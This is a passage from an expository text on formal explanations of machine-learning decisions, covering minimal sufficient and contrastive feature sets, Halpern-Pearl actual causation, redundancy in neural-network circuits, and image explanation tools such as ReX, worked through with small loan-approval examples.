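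The smallest set is much easier to find for a single neuron. Ben's sum is 4 and he needs 2, so the sum can fall by at most 2. Losing the job lowers it by 1, the savings by 1 and the guarantor by 2. We free the features in order of increasing loss for as long as the total loss stays within 2, which frees the job and the savings and leaves {3}. No smaller set would work, and finding this one only required sorting the features by loss. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed that, for a given question, one kind of model is more interpretable than another if answering the question about it belongs to a lower complexity class. By that standard, a single neuron is more interpretable than a deep network, assuming that the classes differ.

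A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so features don't interact. For these models, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest set of features grows only in proportion to the total number of features.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. On networks with two dozen hidden neurons, Ignatiev and colleagues found a subset-minimal sufficient set in about a quarter of a second on average. The hardness results are a reason not to expect this speed on every large network, but they don't show where the difficulty starts.

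### The largest networks so far

According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could find provably subset-minimal sets of features for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. The claims made for larger networks are weaker in two ways.

One option is to let each free feature differ from the instance by at most a radius ε, instead of taking any value. The size of the smallest sufficient set then depends on ε. Cara, the second lender's applicant, has a score of 3a + 4b − 10 with a = b = 1, so she is 3 points short. If each feature may move by at most 0.4, her score can rise by only 2.8, and the refusal holds with no features fixed. At a radius of 0.5 it can rise by 3.5, so one of the two features must stay fixed. At a radius of 1, changing either feature alone could get her the loan, so both must stay fixed. A reader who takes a short set as a reason for the refusal would be misled at the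 smallest radius, where the set is empty.

The other option is to accept that a set may contain superfluous features, because the verifier could not settle every check. De Palma and colleagues tested a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Pixels outside the set could change by at most 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and each check had a limit of 60 seconds. The ordinary algorithm took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels on average. It found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so there was no evidence that any of them was necessary.

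The remedy is to sort the pixels into those that are provably free, those with a counterexample, and those still undecided. When the algorithm tests later pixels, it lets the undecided ones vary as well, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Averaged over only three images, the number of pixels kept rose slightly, to 457, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and the run took about 74 minutes. Keeping all 457 pixels fixed provably preserves the output. However, a counterexample for one pixel may also depend on changes to the undecided pixels, so it doesn't show that the pixel matters when they stay fixed.

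*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that take less computation. It encloses the network's output between linear functions, which give each pixel a worst-case loss, much like Ben's three losses. It frees the pixels with the smallest losses that together fit within the margin, recomputes the bounds for the smaller problem, and repeats. The resulting set provably fixes the output within the radius, but it is minimal only relative to those bounds.

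On a convolutional network for MNIST, with a radius of 0.05, the method's sets averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds to compute. Those of VeriX+, an earlier method with an exact verifier, averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. On a similar network for traffic signs, the method averaged 322 pixels in 7 seconds, and VeriX+ averaged 338 in 185 seconds. The method's sets were smaller in both cases even though only those of VeriX+ are proven minimal. This is possible because subset-minimal sets need not be the smallest. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, the method's sets were larger, with an average of 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that their sets are consistently smaller. They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

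Bassan, Elboher and colleagues first explain a smaller, approximate network, built so that any set of features that fixes its output also fixes the original's. This set may be larger than the original network needs, so they restore the network's detail step by step and shrink the set until it is provably minimal for the original too.

Even the successful cases are long for a human reader, who could look at a hundred or more pixels as a picture but could not read them as a list.

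### A change, a witness and a support

Contrastive sets are shorter but guarantee less. Ann's set {2} means only that some input with different savings gets another output. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it into what they call a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which has three parts. The changed set lists the features that change. The witness is an input that differs from the instance only in those features and gets the new output. The support lists features that must keep their present values. If the changed features take the witness's values and the support features keep theirs, the new output is guaranteed whatever values the remaining features take.

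For Ann, one such explanation changes the savings, with the witness (1,1,0), and has the steady job as its support. In words, "With savings, and as long as you keep your steady job, you would get the loan with or without a guarantor." From this, Ann would have known not to leave her job in order to save. The other explanation changes the guarantor and has no support, because with a guarantor she gets the loan whatever her job and savings. Ben's explanations have no support either, because once he has lost both the job and the guarantor, he is refused with or without savings.

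The computation first finds a contrastive set and its witness by deletion. It then finds a sufficient set for the witness, and the unchanged features in that set are the support. This second stage only has to test unchanged features, since every sufficient set for the witness includes all the changed ones. If a sufficient set left out a changed feature, we could reset that feature to its old value and keep the new output, so a smaller change would have worked.

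Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on the 21 datasets mentioned earlier, using up to 200 instances from each, for a total of 3,755 predictions. Besides the tree ensembles, they trained a ReLU network for each dataset, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and between 273 and 1,121 parameters. The table gives the results for the networks. The counts of changed features include only predictions for which a method found a valid counterfactual, but the times include all its attempts.

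| Method | Valid results out of 3,755 | Features changed: mean | Features changed: median | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 3,755 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 9 | 27.55 |
| Wachter's method | 3,357 | 20.12 | 15 | 4.16 |

The contrastive sets were about as short as DiCE's and slightly faster to compute, and most results came with a guarantee that covered more than the witness. But DiCE changed fewer features in about 20% of the predictions, so the contrastive sets in those cases did not have the fewest features possible. On one dataset with 58 features, the contrastive sets averaged 6.1 features and DiCE's changes averaged 4.2.

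The figures for the other two methods need more caution. Wachter's method minimises a scaled distance, and the count includes every feature that differs from the original, however slightly. Contrastive sets have the opposite bias, because a feature in the set may move across its entire range without penalty, so even a one-feature change can be very large. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking.

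The support contained many more features than the change. On the ReLU networks, it had 20.6 features on average, with a median of 17, while the datasets have about 27 features on average. Only 17.4% of features were free to vary. In 21.8% of cases none were, so the guarantee covered only the witness. On the tree ensembles, the support was smaller, with 8.2 features on average, and 58.3% of features were free. This is partly because some ensembles never use many of their features, and an unused feature is always free.

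For the ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues computed the closest-world explanation, which lists every input that changes the output with the fewest features changed. They treated values as the same when no tree in the ensemble separates them. In the 3,327 runs that finished, the number of closest worlds ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Another 428 runs reached the five-minute limit. These probably had more worlds to list, so the true median is likely to be higher. By comparison, Ann's explanation had two alternatives and fitted in one sentence.

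### Why a short change rests on a long list

The changed set needs only one input that changes the decision, whereas the support must keep the decision the same for every combination of values of the free features.

Suppose a third lender counts 25 yes-or-no qualifications, gives each a weight of 1, and approves anyone with at least 13. Dora has 12, so any one of the 13 she lacks would get her the loan, and her counterfactual explanation is as short as possible. But with that one added she has exactly 13, and if she lost any of them she would be refused again. The support therefore contains all 12 of her original qualifications, and only the 12 she still lacks are free.

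A small change usually puts the witness just past the decision boundary, where changing any one of many features could move it back. Each of these features is a contrastive set for the witness on its own, so by duality every sufficient set for the witness must contain all of these features.

Going further past the boundary can shorten the support. If Cara raises her time in the job from one year to two, her score is exactly 0 and she must keep her £1,000 in savings. If she raises it to three years and four months, a change more than twice as large, the job alone earns the 10 points she needs and her savings no longer matter. Ignatiev and colleagues tried something similar by moving each witness as far past the boundary as the changed features allowed, which took about 4 milliseconds per instance. The average support fell only from 20.6 to 19.3 features, though the share of explanations that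 covered just the witness fell from 21.8% to 11.8%.

So most of the list remains even with a better witness, probably because the guarantee must hold when all the free features take their worst values at once, including combinations that no real person has.

### Shorter lists with weaker guarantees

One can loosen the items on the list and keep the proof, whereas removing items would weaken the guarantee. Kolárik and colleagues describe interval explanations, which let a feature vary within a range instead of fixing it at one value. For Cara, "savings of exactly £1,000" becomes "savings of at least £1,000". The list is no shorter, but the condition is easier to meet.

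Probabilistic sufficiency requires only that the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the free features take random values. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) applies this idea to models like the loan neuron. If each of Ann's free features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, her lack of a guarantor leads to refusal with a probability of 75%, because only an applicant with both a job and savings would still get the loan. At a threshold of 75%, her explanation therefore needs one feature instead of two.

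The figure of 75% depends on how we draw the random values. If most applicants without a guarantor have both a job and savings, lacking a guarantor usually doesn't lead to refusal. To avoid being misleading, a probabilistic explanation would have to state the distribution as well as the probability, which would make it somewhat longer.

Probabilities also break the deletion algorithm, because a single pass no longer guarantees even a subset-minimal set. Adding features to a set that provably fixes the output never undoes the proof, but it can lower a probability. Fixing Ann's lack of a guarantor gives a probability of 3/4, but fixing her steady job as well lowers it to 1/2, since savings alone would then be enough for approval. Suppose we run the algorithm at the 75% threshold and test savings first, then the job, then the guarantor. It keeps the savings, frees the job, keeps the guarantor,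 and returns {2,3}, although {3} alone meets the threshold.

A different approach is to train the network to give short explanations. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network with two outputs, the prediction and a score for each feature. The features whose scores pass a threshold form the explanation. Training rewards correct predictions, explanations that preserve the prediction when the other features change, and explanations with few features. Without the last reward, the network would tend to give long explanations, because the full set of features always preserves the prediction.

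This avoids a separate search for every instance but provides no proof. Training encourages the chosen features to determine the output, but doesn't guarantee that they do so for every input or that all of them are needed. A verifier could check each set afterwards, but that would require the computation the method was meant to avoid. The method also can't explain a model that a lender already uses, because the explanations come from a newly trained network whose decisions may differ.

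## Actual causes when several reasons each suffice

The but-for test finds no cause of Ben's approval because it changes one thing at a time, so it misses any reason when another is sufficient on its own.

Philosophers distinguish two ways this happens. In overdetermination, several reasons hold at once and each is enough, as with Ben's guarantor on one side and his job and savings on the other. In preemption, one reason brings about the outcome and keeps another from doing so. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't. A good theory should find a cause in both kinds of case, and in this example it should count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's.

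### Structural equations and interventions

An influential theory comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. It describes a situation with variables and structural equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. In the loan example, the application form is exogenous. It sets the job J, the savings S and the guarantor G to 0 or 1, and the output O has the equation

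O = (J and S) or G.

A context is one setting of the exogenous variables, such as Ben's form. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To take away Ben's guarantor, we replace the equation for G with G = 0 and recompute everything that depends on G. An intervention on a variable doesn't change the variables it depends on, so if a manager overrules the neuron and sets O to 0, Ben still has his guarantor.

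The choice of variables matters. If the model's only equation is that the bottle shatters when Suzy or Billy throws, nothing in the model distinguishes the two children. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

### Conditions AC1 to AC3

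The simplest version of the definition comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and is now known as the modified definition. A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given context if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that φ becomes false when we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values.
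- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test applied to a set. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and remove her throw, the bottle stays whole. No fact we could hold fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit.

For Ben, holding other features fixed makes no difference, so his actual causes are simply his contrastive sets, {1,3} and {2,3}.

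This holds for any model that contains only features and an output, as long as no feature affects another. Suppose X meets AC2 with some set W. The output can't be in W, because holding it at its actual value would keep φ true. So W contains only features outside X, and we can drop it because these features keep their actual values anyway when X changes. AC2 then requires some input that agrees with the instance outside X and gets a different output, and AC3 requires that X be minimal, which together define a contrastive set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves the same equivalence. If features affect each other, W also matters for the inputs, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the modified definition to that case.

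For independent features, then, the theory gives no new sets, but it does give a term for their members. Halpern calls each member of a cause "part of a cause" and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense. By the hitting-set duality, a feature is part of some cause exactly when it belongs to some sufficient set. All three of Ben's features are therefore parts of causes, while Ann's steady job is not part of any cause of her refusal.

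### Altering other features first

The 2001 and 2005 definitions are more permissive. Before applying the but-for test, we may change other variables to values they did not actually have, provided that X = x still produces the outcome after those changes. Ben's job and his savings each become decisive if we first take away his guarantor, and his guarantor becomes decisive if we first take away his job. Each of these three features is therefore a cause by itself.

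In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the number of such changes into a score called the degree of responsibility. A feature that needs at least k other changes before it becomes decisive has responsibility 1/(k + 1). Each of Ben's features needs one other change, so each has responsibility 1/2. Ann's lack of savings and her lack of a guarantor each have responsibility 1 for her refusal, and her job has 0. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives responsibility under the modified definition as 1 divided by the smallest possible number of variables in X and W combined. Ben's {1,3} has two features and needs nothing held fixed, so the result is again 1/2.

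The score is compact, but it loses information. Ben's guarantor and his job both get 1/2, although the guarantor would be enough by itself and the job would not.

Altering other features first can also produce false causes. One of Halpern's examples, about a prisoner and two gunmen, has the same rule as the loan neuron. In the loan version, Eva has a job and a guarantor but no savings, so her input is (1,0,1). Her guarantor got her the loan. Under the 2001 definition her job is also a cause, because it would have been decisive if she had had savings and no guarantor. The 2005 revision rules this out by requiring the outcome to stay the same when we make only some of the alterations. Eva's job fails this test because it doesn't get her the loan if we remove her guarantor and leave her savings at 0.

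The 2005 definition still had other counterexamples. In an election that A wins against B by 17 votes to 2, it counts only A's voters as causes of the victory. If we add a third candidate C, who gets no votes, B's two voters also become causes, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, the count would have been 9 for A, 8 for C and 2 for B, and one of B's voters could have forced a tie by switching to C. Under the modified definition, each cause is a set of eight of A's voters, since eight switches from A to B would have given B a majority, and B's voters are not part of any cause.

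This verdict is more sensible, but there are 24,310 ways to choose eight voters out of 17, so the full list of causes is far too long to read. The responsibility score is useful here because "each of the 17 voters has responsibility 1/8" fits in one line.

Halpern doesn't claim to have found the right definition, and he writes that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Some results remain doubtful. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival under the older definitions. Under the modified definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. But Kelly and Chockler, like many writers, adopt the convention of calling part of a cause a cause, so the antidote counts as a cause again.

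The philosopher Sander Beckers starts from sufficiency instead. According to the summary of his 2021 work in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a cause is a necessary element of a set that suffices for the outcome. In this simple form, the definition makes each of Ben's features a cause, because the guarantor suffices alone, and the job and the savings suffice together but not separately. Beckers's 2022 paper *Causal Explanations and XAI* turns to explanations of AI systems. For a neural network, starting from sufficiency requires the slow proofs described in the previous section.

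### What the hearer already knows

A cause depends on what happened in one context. Whether it works as an explanation also depends on what the hearer doesn't know. Halpern therefore defines explanation relative to a set K of contexts that the hearer considers possible. As Chockler and Halpern state it, X = x explains φ relative to K under these conditions:

- **EX1.** In every context in K where X = x and φ are true, some member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. Also, setting X to x makes φ true in every context in K.
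- **EX2.** No smaller part of X meets EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

If K contains all eight possible applications, the explanation of Ann's refusal is her sufficient set, {no savings, no guarantor}. Now suppose the hearer knows that nobody who applies to this lender has a guarantor. K shrinks to four applications, and lacking savings leads to refusal in all of them. The causal half of EX1 holds too. Savings alone would have reversed the decision for Ann, and for an applicant with nothing, (0,0,0), the lack of savings and the lack of a job together form a cause. The explanation is therefore just {no savings}. Nothing smaller would work, because K still contains an applicant with a job and savings, whom the neuron approves.

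People often shorten explanations this way, leaving out what the listener takes for granted. The shorter explanation can mislead if that assumption is false. If some applicants do have guarantors, a listener told only "no savings" will overlook a way to get the loan.

Partial explanation is a weaker notion that attaches two probabilities to EX1. The sufficiency score β is the probability that setting X to x produces φ. The probabilistic explanations of the previous section used the same probability, which was 3/4 for Ann's lack of a guarantor. The necessity score α is the probability that some member of X = x is part of a cause, given that X = x and φ are true. For the lack of a guarantor, α is 1, because adding a guarantor would have reversed all three refusals in which one was missing. For Ann's steady job, α is 0.

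In 2021, Ramaravind Mothilal and three colleagues used this framework to compare methods that score features by importance, such as LIME and SHAP, with methods that search for counterfactuals, such as DiCE. Chockler and Halpern approve of the project but show that Mothilal's group changed the definition. The group took K to be the set of all possible inputs, which does not account for what a hearer knows. They also required that some subset of the explanation be an actual cause by itself, whereas Halpern requires only that one member be part of a cause.

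This stricter clause makes explanations longer. Ben's guarantor explains his approval under Halpern's definition but not under the altered one, because the guarantor alone isn't a cause in Ben's own case. The explanation must also include Ben's job or his savings. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election with three voters in which one vote is enough to win. Any one vote is an explanation under Halpern's definition, while the altered definition requires all three.

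They also prove that, when the features are independent and K contains every input, any minimal set that fixes the output meets the causal half of EX1. The sufficient sets of the previous section are therefore explanations in Halpern's sense. The proof doesn't apply to partial explanations, where a feature can have a high β and a very low α.

### Explaining "no tumour"

Many methods explain absences poorly. If a classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan, an explanation can highlight it, but if the output is "no tumour", there is nothing to highlight. Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition covers both outputs. An explanation of "no tumour" must consist of pixels whose values make that output very likely, and at least one of them must belong to a minimal set of pixels that could be changed to produce "tumour".

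Because tumours are rare, a single pixel can score close to 1 on both α and β without explaining the decision. If one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, fixing almost any single pixel leads to "no tumour" with a probability of about 0.999. That pixel may also belong to a set of pixels whose change would produce "tumour".

Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and requiring values of α and β very close to 1. An explanation must then include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. To shorten it, one can restrict K to the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist would when talking to a colleague. One can also use medical knowledge, such as a known minimum tumour size, in which case the explanation only needs to name a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that size.

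These proposals come without an experiment. Chockler and Halpern write that no existing tool for image classifiers could explain an absence, such as "no tumour", because the tools rank pixels by importance and every part of the brain matters equally to that result.

### The same decisions from different wiring

So far the causal models have contained only features and an output. They can also include a network's hidden units as variables, and then the connections between units affect what counts as a cause.

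Suppose the lender replaces the single neuron with a small network. One hidden unit turns on if the applicant has a guarantor, and another turns on if the applicant has both a job and savings. The output neuron approves the loan if either unit is on. Both units are on for Ben, so turning off either one alone doesn't change the approval.

The lender then adds a connection of weight −1 from the guarantor unit to the job-and-savings unit, which still needs a sum of 2 to turn on. With a guarantor the sum is at most 1, so the job-and-savings unit is a backup that can turn on only when the guarantor unit is off. If we turn off Ben's guarantor unit, the backup turns on and the network still approves him. But if we hold the backup at its actual value of 0 and turn off the guarantor unit, the network refuses him. The guarantor unit is therefore an actual cause by itself, and so is Ben's guarantor.

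| Model | Hidden units that are on for Ben | Actual causes among Ben's features |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | none in the model | {job, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor} |
| Two parallel units | both | {job, guarantor} and {savings, guarantor} |
| Guarantor unit with a backup | guarantor unit only | {guarantor} |

All three models approve the same applicants, so their contrastive sets and sufficient sets are identical. Halpern discusses a forest fire example with the same feature, where adding variables for how the fire started turns part of a cause into a cause. He defends this by saying that someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know which unit produced an output. But the wiring seems irrelevant to Ben, who would keep his loan without a guarantor under any of these networks.

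### Causes that single interventions miss

Researchers who study the internals of networks already use models of this kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small network as a causal model in which the input is exogenous and the hidden-layer activations are endogenous. Ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, and patching, which replaces a neuron's value with the one it had on another input, are both interventions. Researchers use them to look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

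*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that testing one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons can each, on its own, raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. When both are active, removing just one barely lowers that activation, so a search that keeps only components with large effects discards both.

Researchers have found preemption in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites two well-known cases. In one, researchers ablated the primary attention heads, which move information between words, and backup heads took over. In the other, called the Hydra effect, later layers compensated for an ablated layer. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the primary component in such cases and miss the backup. This is correct if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. In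 the lender's network, the backup compensates for all of it, so single ablations miss both units.

There is less evidence for simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) later reported a theoretical result that training on hierarchically structured data spreads predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate for the loss of one.

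Some behaviours seem to have no backup mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the circuits that four models use for the concept of animacy. After removing each circuit, the researchers ran the same search on the rest of the network and found almost nothing that could replace it. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. An ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged is even less conclusive because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, the removed component may still have a role if the behaviour is overdetermined.

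One remedy is to patch in both directions. Noising starts from a run on Ben's application and copies in one unit's value from an applicant who has nothing. With the two parallel units, copying either value alone doesn't change the decision. Denoising starts from the applicant who has nothing and copies in one of Ben's values. Either value now leads to approval, so denoising finds both units. If the output neuron needed both units, only noising would find them. Most work on circuits uses noising, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), and so tends to miss alternatives that are each sufficient.

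Denoising doesn't find the backup unit, because its value for Ben is 0 and copying a 0 does nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup units by ablating the primary unit first and then checking which other ablations have a larger effect than before. Turning off Ben's backup unit reverses his approval only when the guarantor unit is already off. To use this method, the researcher must already know which unit is primary.

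By contrast, the actual-cause definition holds the backup at 0 and identifies only the guarantor unit as the cause of this approval. This explains what produced the output, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a network also needs to identify the backup, since it will take over once the cause is removed.

Looking only for causes of the output also misses components that affect it only through other components. Mueller re-examined a published circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how the model computed this feature. When Mueller looked for causes of the feature instead of the output, he found detectors for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found clutter, such as a feature for numbers inside citations.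 Including every such cause would soon make the circuit too long to read.

### What the definition costs

AC2 requires only that some alternative value x′ changes the outcome. A yes-or-no feature has just one alternative value, but a hidden unit can have many, and an extreme one will often change the output. If we allowed any value, nearly every connected unit could count as a cause. We therefore have to decide which values are reasonable, and the usual choices conflict. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* compared setting neurons to zero with giving them values from other inputs, and the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons. Using a neuron's average value is no safer. In Mueller's example, the joint values of two neurons lie on a circle, and their average is the centre, which the network never produces.

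Finding causes can also take a very long time. For independent yes-or-no features, checking whether one feature is an actual cause takes one run of the model. For a set of features, one run is enough to check AC2, but AC3 requires ruling out every smaller set. Chockler and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

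When variables can affect each other, as hidden units do, checking whether even a single variable is a cause requires a search for the right set W of variables to hold fixed, and the problem is NP-complete. For a set of variables, the problem is DP-complete, meaning it combines a search for a W that works with a proof that no smaller cause exists. Checking causes under the 2001 and 2005 definitions is even harder.

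Exhaustive tests are possible for small groups of neurons. Ten neurons have only 1,023 non-empty subsets, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of the groups it studies. For whole networks, Mueller suggests greedy searches, which add one component at a time. A greedy search can miss a redundant pair, because neither member has much effect until the other is removed.

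## Explaining image classifications with pixels and altered images

Each feature in the loan examples has a name, so a change to it is easy to describe. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, and none of them means much alone. Searching for the closest input with a different output still works, but it usually returns an image that looks the same as the original.

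### Why the closest altered image looks the same

Suppose a network's score is simply the sum of its n inputs, and the score must rise by g to reach the decision boundary. The change with the smallest Euclidean length raises every input by the same amount, g/n. Its length is

√(n · (g/n)²) = g/√n.

The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so this change is 388 times shorter than one that puts the whole gap on a single input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the gap is 500, spreading the change evenly raises each input by 0.0033, less than one of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness. A sparse change would have to raise at least 500 inputs from 0 to 1, about enough to turn a 13-by-13 patch from black to white. Anyone could see that patch, but the invisible change is smaller by Euclidean distance, with a length of about 1.3 compared with about 22. Plain L1 distance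 is the same for both, because with equal weights each change adds up to 500.

A real network's weights differ in size and sign, so neighbouring pixels often move in opposite directions and the change looks like faint noise. Real networks also aren't linear, although a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. The argument still roughly holds as long as many inputs have some influence and the gap grows more slowly than the number of these inputs.

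### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the techniques for finding counterfactuals in deep image networks were already well known from research on adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats finding counterfactuals and finding adversarial examples as formally equivalent, since both require finding the closest x′ that the network assigns to another class y′. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks coincide, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their results.

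If counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same, it is unclear why a higher income explains a refused loan but a faint pattern added to an image explains nothing. One answer, given in *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024), is that a person must be able to notice and understand the change, and that the altered image must also be plausible. Plausibility alone is not enough, because adversarial examples can also lie among realistic images, as local errors of the network, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

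Another answer is that an adversarial example is by definition a mistake, whereas an applicant with a higher income may well deserve the loan. This separates adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but it is a poor guide to which changes explain a decision. For example, a network might label an unsmiling face as smiling when someone makes a watermark in the corner bolder. The new label is wrong, but the altered photograph would show an engineer that the network relies on the watermark.

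The first answer therefore seems better. The network would have given another label if the faint pattern had been there, but describing that pattern takes up to 150,528 numbers. An image method has to supply units of change that a person can recognise, whereas a feature such as income has a name before the search begins.

### Covering regions with ReX

One way to do this is to allow no change except covering parts of the photograph with a fixed colour. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) describes an earlier method that greys out the least informative segments of an image one by one until the network misclassifies what is left. ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, needs only the network's outputs to search for a minimal set of pixels that still gets the original label when a mask covers the rest.

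1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of rectangles and run the network on each result. There are 15 combinations with at least one rectangle visible.
3. Score each rectangle's responsibility. Find the smallest combination that includes the rectangle, gets the original label and has no rectangle to spare. The score is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in it, or 0 if there is no such combination. If the label requires both rectangles on the left, each scores 1/2.
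4. Cut the high-scoring rectangles into four again and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the label requires two rectangles together, leave one uncovered while refining the other, then swap them. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts score the same.
5. Start again from other random cuts, 20 times by default. Share each rectangle's score equally among its pixels, average over all the runs, and rank the pixels.
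6. Start from a fully masked image and uncover pixels in order of rank until the network returns the original label.

Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bus that has a person standing in front of it. The map of scores is crude after one run, but after a hundred its highest peak is at the rear tyre, which is enough on its own for the label "bus". The front tyre is enough only when combined with a small piece of the rear one.

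The final set always gets the label, but it may contain superfluous pixels because step 6 never removes any. More importantly, ReX shows only that these pixels get the label when everything else has the mask's colour, whereas a formal proof covers every background. A minimal set of this kind is really a contrastive set for the blank image. It contains the pixels one would have to add to the blank image to get "bus", but the photograph might keep that label without the tyre.

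### How small the regions are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer, ViT, which processes an image as a series of patches. The table gives the average share of the image that the network needed to return its original label.

| Tool | Access to the network | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
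|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | outputs | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | outputs | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | outputs | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| GradientSHAP | gradients | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX had the smallest average for all three networks, and also on the three other datasets in the study. The other tools only rank or score pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied step 6 of their own method to each ranking. The table therefore compares how well the tools rank pixels for this one purpose, which the other tools were not designed for. ReX's explanations averaged 3% to 5% of the image for the two convolutional networks and 14% to 22% for ViT, though Chockler and colleagues give the 3% to 5% figure without excepting ViT.

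Even 3.3% of a 224-by-224 image is about 1,700 pixels. People can take that in at a glance if the pixels form a tyre, but some of the pixels in an explanation can lie outside the object. In VOC2012, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects, 64% of the pixels in ReX's explanations for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. On ECSSD, which has more complex scenes, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 67% against ReX's 62%.

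ReX did worse on a common measure called the deletion curve, which tracks the network's confidence in its label as one removes pixels from the most important to the least. A good ranking should make confidence fall quickly, which gives a low score. On ImageNet with ResNet50, ReX scored 0.34 and GradientSHAP 0.10. Chockler and colleagues argue that the measure is misleading. They have an interest in saying so, but their reason is good. One of their photographs shows a starfish with four separate regions that each get the label "starfish". Deleting one region leaves three others, so confidence stays high even if the ranking is accurate.

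### Several regions for one label

Like Ben's loan, the starfish label is overdetermined, so an explanation that shows only one region leaves out the others. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool for finding more of these regions. It takes the pixel ranking from ReX, places a circular "searchlight" on a random part of the image and masks everything outside it. If the network returns the original label, the tool trims the circle to the pixels needed for that label. If not, it widens the circle and then moves it towards pixels with higher scores. Finally, it selects regions that don't overlap.

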